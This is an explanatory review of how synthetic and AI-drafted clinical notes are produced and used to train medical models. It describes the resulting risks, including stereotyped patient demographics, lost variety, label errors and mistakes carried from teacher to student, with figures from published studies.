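# Risks of Training Clinical AI on Notes and Records Written by Language Models

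## What synthetic clinical records are and why models are trained on them

A synthetic clinical record is a medical note or patient file written by a computer model rather than by a person documenting a real visit. Some of these records describe people who never existed, and others are rewrites of real notes. Researchers, companies and hospitals use them to train other medical models, mainly because real records are private, expensive to label and short on unusual cases. Training on synthetic records is risky because the new model learns what patients are like from the first model's writing. It can pick up the first model's habits, gaps and mistakes, some of which a reader of the records could not detect.

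A clinical note is free text about a patient that a clinician writes or at least approves. Examples include discharge summaries, radiology reports and the few lines a nurse types at the emergency desk. Notes are stored alongside coded data in the electronic health record (EHR), the patient's digital file. *A review on generative AI models for synthetic medical text* (Loni, Poursalim and colleagues, 2025) lists what an EHR usually contains: demographic details, symptoms, diagnoses, lab values, medications, procedures, images, physiological signals and descriptive text. The coded data records a diagnosis as an entry from a standard list, such as the International Classification of Diseases, while the free text lets a doctor say how sure the diagnosis is and what the patient complained of.

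A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next word or word fragment (a token) from a very large body of text. To write a note, it takes an instruction, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It does not use a patient's data unless someone has put that data in the prompt. If the prompt mentions chest pain but no age, any age in the finished note comes from the model's probabilities and a random draw.

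Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Each example pairs an input x (say, a note) with a wanted output y (say, a diagnosis, or a summary of the note), and the procedure adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is to say that it makes the wanted output more probable, token by token. The formula has no term for whether y is true or for who wrote it. When another model wrote the examples, the process is distillation: a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a generator, which researchers also call the teacher. Teams that fine-tune on generated notes often describe the work as data augmentation, but the relation between the two models is the same.

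### Reasons for using them

Researchers most often give privacy as their reason for using synthetic records, and it was the objective of nine of the twelve studies of synthetic medical text that Loni and colleagues discuss. US federal rules let a hospital release notes freely only after someone has removed the identifying details, and free text is hard to clean because a name, an employer or an unusual accident can turn up in any sentence. Even cleaned databases come with conditions. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* that users of MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records for research, may not upload its data to closed models such as GPT-4. Synthetic records seem to avoid these privacy problems because their patients are invented, but a generator trained on real records can repeat pieces of them, so privacy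 tests look for this repetition.

Synthetic records can also reduce the need for manual labelling. A model learning to find diagnoses in letters needs examples in which someone, usually a clinician with little time to spare, has already marked the diagnoses. When letters are generated from structured data, the right answers exist before the letters do, so nobody has to annotate them. For *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, a team randomly sampled and combined structured data from 41,175 cancer patients and had Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, write 75,000 discharge letters from the result. The team then fine-tuned MedGemma 27B, a medical language model, on the pairs of letters and data. The evaluation included 30 real letters. *Enhancing and Not Replacing Clinical Expertise* also addressed a shortage of data, starting with 100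 real colonoscopy reports from one Romanian hospital. Two gastroenterologists wrote prompts that reproduced the style and vocabulary of such reports, and the team compared extraction models trained on real reports, synthetic reports and an equal mix.

Synthetic records are also used because some cases are rare in real ones. *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models*, a study of synthetic operative notes, lists rare conditions and infrequent treatments among the barriers to training. If a disease appears in three notes out of ten thousand, a model can be right almost every time by never diagnosing it. Extra synthetic cases are meant to correct this, and sometimes they do. Rao and colleagues cite a system called FairPlay, which generated records for under-represented patient groups and improved predictions of death by up to 21% on the F1 score. That score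 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

Synthetic examples can also far outnumber real ones, as they did in *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes*. The researchers warned that a model might learn the generator's style instead of the clinical pattern, and they kept synthetic text out of the test data. The generator was also probably trained on the least text about the cases it has to supply, a problem that more data will not remove.

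### Extent and main uses

Rao and colleagues found 59 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2020 and early April 2025, in which language models generated biomedical data. Of these, 47 date from 2024 or 2025. Forty studies trained models on synthetic data alone, 15 used it to supplement real data, and four used it to protect privacy. About two thirds of the studies used commercial models whose weights the researchers could not inspect. Most of the datasets had fewer than 10,000 samples.

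This count is best read as a minimum, because the reviewers excluded 46 papers that were not published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and companies don't have to publish what they train on. The datasets have also grown. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) deals with about a million machine rewrites of real notes.

Much of the work concerns extraction and coding, which both turn free text into structured entries. The cancer letters are one example, and another in the review is a set of synthetic radiology reports from which a model learned to detect where a cancer had spread. Other teams train models to summarise discharge notes or consultations. A system called NoteChat generates dialogue by having several model instances plan, role-play and polish conversations between patient and physician. Decision support covers models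 that predict readmission, help to diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder from interviews, or sort patients' messages by urgency. A clinician can compare a summary with the chart to find what is missing, but has much less to check when given only a risk score or urgency level.

### The deliberate route

In most of the studies above, a team sets out to make a dataset, chooses a generator and knows which records came from it. This can be called the deliberate route, and an invented case shows its steps.

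An emergency department wants a model that reads the first note on a patient and proposes a triage level on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). The department cannot release its own notes, so the developer uses a generator to write 20,000 notes on adults with chest pain, each with a triage level. One note describes Robert Hale, 58, a smoker with high blood pressure. He has had crushing pain behind the breastbone for an hour that spreads to his left arm, and he is sweating. The note assigns him level 2 and ends by recording that staff told him he was in good hands.

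The prompt specified only an adult with chest pain. The generator made the patient a man and a smoker, gave him textbook pain, and added the comforting last line. The developer now fine-tunes a smaller model on the 20,000 pairs of note and level. Each pair shifts the smaller model's weights a little, so that it becomes more likely to answer "2" when given a note like Hale's. Some months later, a real 44-year-old woman arrives with nausea and a dull ache across her chest. The smaller model must assign her a level, and everything it learned about chest pain during fine-tuning came from the generator.

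### The unplanned route

Text from a language model can also enter a training set without anyone deciding to use synthetic data. The usual source is the ambient scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. With the patient's consent, the clinician records the visit on a phone. A transcript goes to Microsoft's cloud, and within minutes the software drafts the history, examination, results, and assessment and plan, which the clinician can edit.

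Once the clinician signs this draft, it is an ordinary clinical note about a real visit, though a model generated many of its words. If Robert Hale had been a real patient, his doctor might have corrected a dose in the draft and signed it. Two years later, the hospital might export that note with a million others to train its own triage model, believing that people had written them.

Estimates of how far AI text has spread through medical records depend on what is counted, and counts of hospitals give high figures. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) covers the 2,784 US hospitals that use record software from Epic, the country's largest vendor. By June 2025, 62.6% of them belonged to a health system that had introduced an ambient scribe or was introducing one. This measure can overstate use, because it counts a hospital in full even if only a few of its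 clinics have the tool. It also covers only the 42.4% of US hospitals that use Epic. A broader 2024 survey, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, found that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals used generative AI of any kind inside the EHR.

AI use is lower when measured by individual doctor. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which ran in January and February, 30% of physicians said they used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024, and 28% used it for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21%. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes physicians who are only aware of AI tools in their practice. Use was lower in British general practice in August 2025, when 14% of the 1,003 doctors who answered the survey in *Ambient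 AI in primary care* used an AI scribe and another 39% intended to adopt one soon.

For anyone who later trains on the records, the share of notes written with AI assistance matters more than either of these. At Vanderbilt, it rose from 4.2% of outpatient and emergency visit notes to 20.1% in about eleven weeks, after the hospital opened the tool to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) found AI assistance in 8.6% of 315,242 notes from 14 emergency departments of Inova, a health system in Virginia. The study covered May 2024 to June 2025, but most clinicians gained access only in March 2025, so the share was presumably higher by the end. Still, a hospital can count as an adopter while people write most of its notes without AI.

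Most of the wording in an AI-drafted note survives the physician's editing. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 pilot with 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis. Across the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. The same physicians rated 356 drafts for errors. They found invented content in 11.5% and omissions in 18%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Because they rated the drafts before correction, these figures don't show how many errors stayed in the record. The editing data are a better guide to what a model later trained on these notes would learn from, and they suggest it would be mostly AI-written text.

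None of these studies tracked whether the notes were later used to train a model. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which future models increasingly risk training on such material. In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) explains how the loop could damage diagnosis, but concedes that the clinical harm is so far a theoretical extrapolation. That seems right, because although model-written text is entering records in quantity, nobody has published a measurement of how much of it has been used to train models.

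The two routes also differ in what the developer can find out afterwards. A team that generates its own data can name the generator, keep the prompts and discard a bad batch. With hospital notes, the developer has to rely on the metadata. Inova's data warehouse marked which notes were written with the scribe, which let Kashiouris and colleagues count them, but the mark applied to whole notes and could not separate the doctor's sentences from the software's. A later developer can use the mark only if it is included in the exported data.

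By either route, four things can pass from the generator to the student. The first is a skewed picture of patients, such as one in which nearly everyone with chest pain is a man in late middle age. The second is a loss of variety, in which unusual presentations and rare causes drop out and only cases like Hale's textbook heart attack remain. The third is plainly wrong content, such as a triage level that would leave a dangerous case in the waiting room. The fourth is a hidden trait, a lasting tendency of the generator such as a readiness to reassure, which the student may take on even from records in which no reader could find it.

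## How language models write the records, and which choices are left to them

A generated record combines details that someone gave the language model with details that the model filled in. Robert Hale's note came from a prompt for an adult with chest pain, so the model filled in nearly all of it. Other methods give the model more information and leave it less to fill in, but every method leaves it some details.

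Some notation makes this precise. Let s be the source (a prompt, a table of codes or a real note), f the clinical facts in the finished note, and x its text. The probability that the generator writes x is

p(x | s) = Σ_f p(f | s) · p(x | f, s),

where p(f | s) covers the choice of facts and p(x | f, s) the choice of words. If the source states that the patient is a man, and the generator follows it, p(f | s) is zero for every version with a woman. If the source doesn't mention sex, the share of men in the dataset approaches whatever probability the generator gives to a man in that context. Writing 200,000 notes instead of 20,000 reproduces this probability more exactly, but it brings the dataset no closer to the hospital's real patients.

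Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, sort generation methods by how developers steer the model. Plain prompting uses instructions and perhaps a few examples. Scenario-driven generation draws each case from an explicit list of patients and encounters, and template-guided generation imposes a standard document layout. Developers can also put guidelines or sample documents in the prompt, have several model instances talk to each other, add rounds of critique and revision, or transform existing text. Most pipelines chain several of these methods. According to the survey, the source defines the facts, so that "the model does not invent clinical truth". This is a reasonable aim, but most of the pipelines below don't achieve it, because no source specifies everything a note has to contain.

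### Prompting from a scenario or from coded data

*A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes how NHS England built a dataset of 70 fictional patients, each with 20 to 50 notes covering a whole hospital stay. Synthea, a program that simulates patient populations, supplies basic details such as age and gender. The reason for admission comes from a hand-picked table of common reasons for each sex and age band. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generates nearly everything after that. It writes the patient's past illnesses and current medications, picks a ward, estimates the length of stay and drafts a timeline of ward rounds, reviews and operations. Further calls to the model add staff, fuller descriptions and next steps to each event, and a final call turns each event into a note.

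If Hale's record had come from this pipeline, Synthea would have generated his age, 58, and his sex, and the reason for his admission, a suspected heart attack, would have come from the table. GPT-4o would have made up his smoking, his high blood pressure, the drugs he takes at home and his treatment plan.

When the team left allergies to GPT-4o, it gave almost every patient an allergy to penicillin. They fixed this by drawing allergies at random according to their national prevalence and adding the result to the prompt, so the allergy became part of the source instead of being left to the generator. A penicillin allergy is common enough that no single record with one looks wrong, so the error shows only when someone reads many records together. The fix works for only one variable at a time, and past illnesses and medications are still generated by GPT-4o.

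The pipeline gives each fictional staff member a writing style, such as bullet points or flowing prose, and a personal rate of typing errors. These differences change the wording of the notes but not their clinical content. The team has not yet added stays in which the first clinical impression turns out to be wrong or treatment causes a complication, though it lists both as possible improvements. A model trained on these notes would therefore probably be given few examples of doctors changing their minds.

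Coded data can determine much more of a record. The German discharge letters in *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models* began as entries that rule-based "recipes" selected from the hospital's database. Ordinary software wrote the tables of laboratory values and medications, using layouts the team had found in real letters. Qwen3-235B wrote only the medical history and the hospital course, working from the same coded entries. In a letter of this kind, Hale's age, diagnosis, blood results and aspirin dose would all come from a database. But the code for a heart attack doesn't record that the pain was crushing, that he waited an hour before calling for help or that the doctor at first suspected something else. A narrative needs some of these details, and the language model has to supply them.

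Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, set out to train a model that reads a note and assigns the codes that US insurers require for payment. For each synthetic note, they drew one diagnosis code at random and generated other diagnoses that could plausibly accompany it. They also took a description of structure and writing style from a real document, leaving out the patient's details. A language model then wrote a note to fit the codes and the style. The notes therefore partly reflect the hospital's real documentation habits, but the generator estimated which illnesses occur together. Given the code for a heart attack, a generator might add high blood pressure and smoking to nearly every patient, much as GPT-4o added penicillin allergies.

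### Expanding short annotated phrases

Another method starts from phrases that clinicians have marked in real notes. Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, wanted a model that could find 109 psychiatric concepts, such as hopelessness or delusions, in Spanish notes. They also wanted to be able to publish the model without exposing patients. Clinicians had already annotated notes from a hospital in Manizales, Colombia. The team checked the marked phrases for identifying details, gave only those phrases to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and prompted it to write a sentence in a clinician's style containing each one. They shuffled these sentences together with some about physical complaints and joined them in groups of one to six to make 1,223 short documents.

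The source here specifies a symptom and its wording, and the generator writes the rest of the sentence. Chance determines which sentences appear in the same document. The prompts also had no instructions to include symptoms that a patient denied, had years ago or reported in a relative, so the generator determined how often these appeared.

Llama often added symptoms that nobody had requested. When the team searched the documents with an older pattern-matching tool, built from the hospital's annotated notes, the number of labelled symptoms rose from 3,440 to 5,427. A student model trained without the added labels had an average F1 score across concepts of 0.49, compared with 0.79 for one trained with them. If a text mentions two symptoms but its labels list only one, the student learns to ignore the other. For example, given the phrase "crushing chest pain", the generator would very likely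 add sweating and pain in the left arm, and a student trained without labels for those symptoms would learn not to report them.

### Rewriting real notes

A language model has the least to invent when it starts from a complete note. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* used three small open-weight models to paraphrase 4.6 million notes from the research databases MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. The prompt asked for a diverse paraphrase in high-quality English, as medical professionals would write it. Each model paraphrased the collection twice, once as whole notes and once in chunks of about 150 words. Together, the models produced 9.1 billion words.

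The source fixes the patient, the illness and the treatment, which should leave only the wording to the generator. The team checked this on 25 notes by having Google's Gemini split the originals and rewrites into single claims and compare them. The originals supported 90% of the claims in Llama's rewrites and 97% of those in Mistral's. Omissions were more common. Llama's rewrites kept 59% of the original facts and Mistral's kept 81%. On the five longest notes, Llama kept 31% of the facts when it rewrote the whole note at once. Rewriting in chunks raised this to 79% but made unsupported claims more frequent, because a model that sees part of a note may fill a gap with something plausible when the real answer is in another chunk. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and a model did the checking, but the training results below are consistent with them.

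One rewrite also changed how certain a finding was, stating that an MRI "confirmed" a diagnosis that was only likely in the original. Others described a current smoker as a former smoker, a tobacco user as a non-smoker, and an iron test as iron treatment. A rewrite of Hale's note could therefore get his age and symptoms right but change his smoking history, or turn a suspected heart attack into a definite one.

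How much this matters depends on the student model's task. Models trained on rewrites predicted death in hospital, readmission and the billing group about as well as models trained on the originals. For assigning diagnosis codes from a list of nearly 8,000, F1 fell by 4 to 10%, though rewriting in chunks recovered much of the loss. These comparisons used rewritten notes for testing as well as training. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting gives up privacy protection, since every rewrite follows a real patient's note.

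### Fine-tuning a generator on real notes

A team can also fine-tune the generator itself on real notes, so that its probabilities move closer to what the hospital's clinicians write. Specialised medical models already exist, including GatorTronGPT (2023) and Asclepius (2024). Asclepius was trained on clinical-style notes generated from published biomedical text, to avoid using private records.

Term2Note, which Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) present in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*, uses real notes but tries to limit what they reveal. It works in four steps:

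1. Software splits each discharge note into up to six sections, such as examinations or medications, and extracts the terms that belong to SNOMED CT, a standard clinical vocabulary.
2. A small language model learns, from 122,000 real notes, to write each section from its terms and the sections before it.
3. Given the terms of another note, the model writes several candidate versions.
4. A different model measures how predictable each candidate is, and the pipeline keeps the most predictable one.

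Step 4 uses Asclepius, a model trained on synthetic notes, to help select the next synthetic notes. Selecting for predictability improves fluency but presumably also favours ordinary over unusual phrasing.

For Hale, the terms might be chest pain, hypertension and aspirin. A term alone doesn't show whether the patient had chest pain or denied it, or whether the doctor started aspirin or stopped it. The generator fills in these details based on what is usual in notes with those terms. This is better grounded than a guess from general text, but it still tends to describe the typical patient.

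Wu and colleagues can also apply differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the output. This adds noise while the generator trains and, if the team chooses, to the terms as well. Adding noise to the terms lowered their average similarity to the originals from 0.82 to 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. With both protections on, even the diagnoses may differ from those in the source. Two physicians each checked 20 of the generated notes for faults, some with protected terms and some without. One found no clinical problem in 45% of them. The faults they found included conflicting medications and, in the second physician's set, a stomach-acid drug described as an antibiotic.

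*Leveraging SFT and RL for Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Supplementary Annotated Data* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the US health data company Truveta, describes a generator trained with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high score. The generator writes notes and labels the diseases and symptoms in them. According to the company's summary, *Generating synthetic clinical notes to improve biomedical AI*, experienced annotators who didn't know which notes were real gave 20 synthetic notes an average of 3.66 out of 5 for realism and 20 real ones 3.64. Raters in such a test judge each note separately, so 70 notes with a penicillin allergy could all pass, even if the allergy is too common across the whole set.

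### Simulating a conversation

In a simulated consultation, one model instance plays the patient and another the clinician. The source is usually a description of the case, which only the patient's side can see. In one study that Apartsin and Aperstein describe, GPT-4o-mini played patients from a dataset of 41 diseases and 132 symptoms, with access to all, 80% or half of a case's symptoms. The clinician model had to ask the question that would most reduce its uncertainty about the diagnosis:

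q* = argmax_q I(D; A_q | H).

Here D is the diagnosis, A_q is the answer to question q, H is the conversation so far, and I measures how much the answer is expected to reveal about the diagnosis. The study used these conversations to test diagnostic questioning, not to train a student, but it shows what a simulated conversation leaves to the models. Even if the case description fixes every fact about the patient, a fact will be missing from the transcript if the clinician model never asks about it. Suppose Hale's description mentions a father who died of a heart attack at 50. A student trained on the transcript will not see this unless the clinician model asks about his family.

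Apartsin and Aperstein warn that the two instances can also drift from the case, contradict it or settle into easy exchanges. Starting from real notes, as the system NoteChat does, keeps the conversation closer to an actual patient, but the dialogues then have the same mix of patients as the notes.

### Labels and model judges

A training example needs both a text and an answer, called a label. In label-first annotation, the developer chooses the label and the generator writes a text to match, such as a chest-pain note for triage level 2. In label-after annotation, a person, a program or another model labels the text after it is written. The risk of label-first data is that the text doesn't fit the label, or fits only the generator's representation of it.

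In one study, also in the survey, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages as if from women recovering from a caesarean section, each to a severity level stated in the prompt. The same model, with no further training, then identified the levels from the messages almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98. This shows that the messages match GPT-4o-mini's own criteria for severity, but not that a midwife would assign the same levels. Apartsin and Aperstein say that the labels still need validation.

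Cook and colleagues also started from codes, but they labelled the notes after generating them. Their software searched a code database for candidates that matched each line, and a language model selected the codes that the line supported. Labelling afterwards catches diagnoses that the generator added on its own, which the Colombian team needed a separate tool to find, but it also puts the labelling model's mistakes into the reference labels.

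Label-after annotation can also be used on real notes. Woo, Burkhart and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic data distillation enables the extraction of clinical information at scale*, had Llama 3.1 70B write questions about real discharge summaries, with answers, supporting quotations and explanations. They then fine-tuned smaller Llama models on about 634,000 of these questions. The larger model determined what was worth asking, which answer was right and which questions were hard, and the smaller models' abilities closely reflected those choices. For example, some questions had no answer in the note. A smaller model trained without any of these recognised none of the unanswerable yes-or-no questions in the test, while the one trained on the full set recognised 88% of them.

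Many pipelines then use another model call as a judge, which scores, rejects or rewrites the output. NHS England's validator compares each note with the patient's details and timeline, corrects any discrepancies, and can repeat this several times. This is a sensible way to catch a wrong drug or a missing result, but because the validator allows any extra detail that is realistic and consistent, it accepts most of what the generator invents. Poulett and colleagues note that model judges can also favour longer answers or the answer presented first. Apartsin and Aperstein add that a critic model with the same weaknesses as the generator may approve its errors.

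The larger limitation is that such a judge reads one record at a time. It should pass Hale's note, which is plausible, and every similar note about a male smoker in his fifties. Only a count across the whole dataset would show that almost no women in it had chest pain.

### Gains from synthetic records

Several teams have shown on real notes that student models trained on synthetic records can still be useful. The table gives F1 scores from four of these tests. The tasks and the exact form of F1 differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

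| Task, tested on real notes | Real data alone | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 109 psychiatric concepts (Frydman-Gani and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.79, synthetic alone |
| Assigning 20 broad groups of diagnosis codes (Wu and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.48 to 0.55, synthetic alone |
| Extracting clinical concepts at Truveta (Cao and colleagues) | 0.855 | 0.867, added to real |
| Assigning rare diagnosis codes (rewritten MIMIC notes) | 0.036 | 0.104, added to real |

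Students trained only on synthetic data came close to otherwise identical students trained on real data, but didn't match them. The Colombian result looks somewhat better if the comparison includes other base models, because the synthetic-data student equalled or beat three of the eleven models that the team had fine-tuned on real notes. The team can also share that student with other hospitals, an advantage that the score doesn't measure. The Term2Note range covers several privacy settings, and the scores don't improve as privacy loosens. The experiment used only 204 notes, so much of the variation is probably noise, and the best figure of 0.55 deserves less weight than the range.

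Adding synthetic data to real data raised the scores in both of the other tests. Truveta's gain is about one point on a 100-point scale, and its generator produced a similar gain on a public set of biomedical abstracts, from 88.5 to 89.5. The relative gain was much larger for rare codes. Adding Mistral's chunk-by-chunk rewrites nearly tripled the score on 391 codes that each appeared only ten times in the data. This was a real improvement on the cases for which hospitals have the least data, but the student model still missed most of these codes or assigned them wrongly. The rewrites also only reworded the records of the same few patients, without adding new patients with the same disease.

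Distillation can also produce a student that is better than its teacher at a narrow task. Woo and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter student answered 89% of 1,000 manually reviewed questions correctly, against 76% for the 70-billion-parameter teacher. On questions about eligibility for a drug trial, which people had annotated on 100 real notes, the student's balanced accuracy was 0.93, against the teacher's 0.89. The teacher did better on a third test, from a public competition. A hospital can run the smaller model on its own hardware, which keeps patient data on site and costs less.

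The German extraction model did well on real letters too. Clinicians and a medical student checked its output on 30 of them, counting an entry as correct only if every part of it was. The model got 93% of medications right, 79% of diagnoses and 61% of procedures. Medications may have scored highest because the medication list is the part of the synthetic letters that software copied directly from the database, or they may simply be easier to extract.

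Scores on synthetic test data are harder to interpret, and Apartsin and Aperstein found that most studies in their survey report only these scores. Fine-tuning raised the score of Cook and colleagues' coding model from 0.18 to 0.70 on held-out synthetic notes. Experts then reviewed the labels on 100 synthetic charts and rejected those they considered wrong. The model scored 0.44 against the remaining labels. It found 86% of the accepted codes, but only about a third of the codes it assigned were among them. The two tests covered different sets of codes, so not all of the drop is due to the labels. But if the model that writes the training labels assigns too many codes, a model trained on them will too, and the extra codes will count as correct in a test labelled by the same model.

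## Stereotyped patients in generated records

When a prompt asks for a patient with a given disease, a language model tends to write about the most typical one, as a doctor might when inventing a single teaching case. This is fine for one note but distorts a large dataset. For example, about three quarters of American patients with multiple sclerosis are women. If a model picks the typical patient every time, a thousand notes about the disease will include almost no men, and the link between sex and the disease will look much stronger in the dataset than it is.

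### Counting the patients

In an early study, *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,000 short patient presentations for each of 18 diagnoses, using ten prompts 100 times each, and compared the patients' race and sex with US figures. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of the 1,000 cases and a Black woman in 810. It wrote mostly about men for COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect the sexes about equally. It generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, except in hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where it overrepresented them.

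Random sampling doesn't seem to cause the stereotyping. Zack and colleagues varied the temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model departs from its most likely output, and the results hardly changed between 0 and 1. More likely, the model's probabilities are skewed because medical writing mentions some kinds of patient much more often than others.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, extended the test to seven open-weight models from three families: Qwen, Llama 2 and Yi. They put the names of 20 diseases into ten standard prompts and generated 100 records from each combination, which gave 20,000 records per model and 140,000 in all. Software extracted each patient's sex and race, and people checked the results. For each group, the team then calculated the statistical parity difference,

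SPD = P_generated − P_real,

where P_generated is the group's share of the generated records for a disease and P_real is its share of real US patients. They counted a difference of more than 10 percentage points either way as over- or under-representation, and used chi-square tests to check whether the generated and real distributions differed.

Four of the models had a significant gender skew in 18 of the 20 diseases. The two exceptions were prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, where anatomy largely determines the patient's gender. The table shows the percentage of women for five of the other 18 diseases.

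| Disease | Real | Qwen 1.8B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Yi 6B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 75.8 | 71.7 | 91.8 | 97.3 | 81.8 | 91.1 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| Major depression | 63.3 | 67.0 | 86.4 | 98.5 | 44.7 | 84.8 | 56.6 | 44.3 |
| Huntington disease | 50.0 | 27.9 | 11.0 | 24.2 | 20.8 | 7.7 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Hypertension | 47.8 | 44.4 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 14.9 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
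| HIV | 18.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

When a disease was more common in one sex, most of the models exaggerated that sex's share of patients. Where the real split was close to even, they generated mostly male patients. For example, high blood pressure affects men and women almost equally, but every model except the smallest generated mostly male patients with it.

Model size is a poor guide when choosing a model to generate records. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models write more complete but also more biased records, though they also report that the trend was not statistically significant. The trend is clear in the Qwen family but weak in the Yi family, where the 6-billion and 34-billion-parameter models made nearly the same share of hypertension patients women. The smallest Qwen model is also a poor example of fairness, because it often failed to state a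 sex at all and split patients fairly evenly for many diseases regardless of the true sex ratio. That split was about right for hypertension but badly wrong for HIV.

Errors in race were less consistent. Most models over-represented white patients in rheumatoid arthritis, colon cancer, bacterial pneumonia, Huntington disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Llama 2 13B made 98.8% of rheumatoid arthritis patients white, compared with an actual 53.7%. But white patients were too rare in other diseases, and Yi 34B made 77.2% of hypertension patients Black, compared with an actual 14.7%. Averaged over all diseases and models, the excess of white patients was only 0.89 percentage points, because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The only error all seven models shared was generating too few Hispanic patients, by an average of 11.93 points. For some models, part of this shortfall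 came from records that stated no race, but Yi 34B almost always stated one and still fell 13 points short.

Newer models have not clearly improved. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) examined 15,000 cases of heart and vascular disease generated with GPT-4 and another 15,000 generated with its successor, GPT-4o. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o over-represented men in 11, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four. It still made 93% of its heart attack patients men, compared with about 61% in reality.

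In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated Zack's test on o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In the median condition, o3-mini over-represented Black patients by 44 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4 in the older study. The two models under-represented women by 27 and 23 points, respectively. In 20 sampled reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 referred to a disease being "more prevalent in" some group but never gave a figure. Docking and colleagues suggest that this reasoning may strengthen the stereotype. The sample is small, and the GPT-4 figures come from the older study rather than a new run.

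A check for repetitive text would miss this problem. In the same experiment, fewer than 0.1% of the vignette pairs the team compared were near-duplicates. The models varied their wording a good deal while writing about the same kinds of people.

### Stereotypes in the rest of the record

A patient's sex or race can also affect what else the generator writes. *Almost Clinical* (2026) tested this with synthetic mental health records, using prompts that varied the patient's ethnicity but kept the story otherwise identical. In Llama's records, the word "cocaine" appeared 259 times for one group and 1,857 times for another. An earlier experiment, *Unmasking and Quantifying Racial Bias of Large Language Models*, removed any mention of race from patient profiles in published case reports, then had GPT models write reports on the same patient with different races. The review *Evaluating and addressing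 demographic disparities in medical large language models* says that GPT-3.5 fabricated patient histories and produced racially skewed diagnoses in this experiment. The review also lists studies that found no such differences, including one on the emotional tone of GPT's healthcare texts, so the effect evidently depends on the model and on what researchers measure.

Some of the wording is openly negative. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* gives "drug addict", "non-compliant" and "poor historian" as examples from real records, where clinicians can copy such terms from note to note. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* cites a test in which several models also frequently wrote "addict" and "alcoholic", especially when the prompt contained those words. Better prompts reduced this but did not reliably stop it. A generator that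 rewrites real notes could therefore carry a clinician's disapproval into the synthetic version.

The model that writes the records may also write their training labels. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), all nine frontier models tested recommended less intensive treatment when a case description contained stigmatizing language than when it was neutral. If such a model assigned triage levels to notes, a model trained on those labels could learn to rate patients described as non-compliant as less urgent.

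Labels can also vary with the patient's sex when the wording is otherwise the same. Krieger and colleagues took 50 real cardiovascular notes, made a male and a female version of each, and had GPT-4o list the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times per version. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 cases and was worse for the woman in eight of them. In four cases, GPT-4o ranked anxiety or panic disorder higher for the woman. The differences in rank were mostly small, and the study doesn't show that they would delay treatment.

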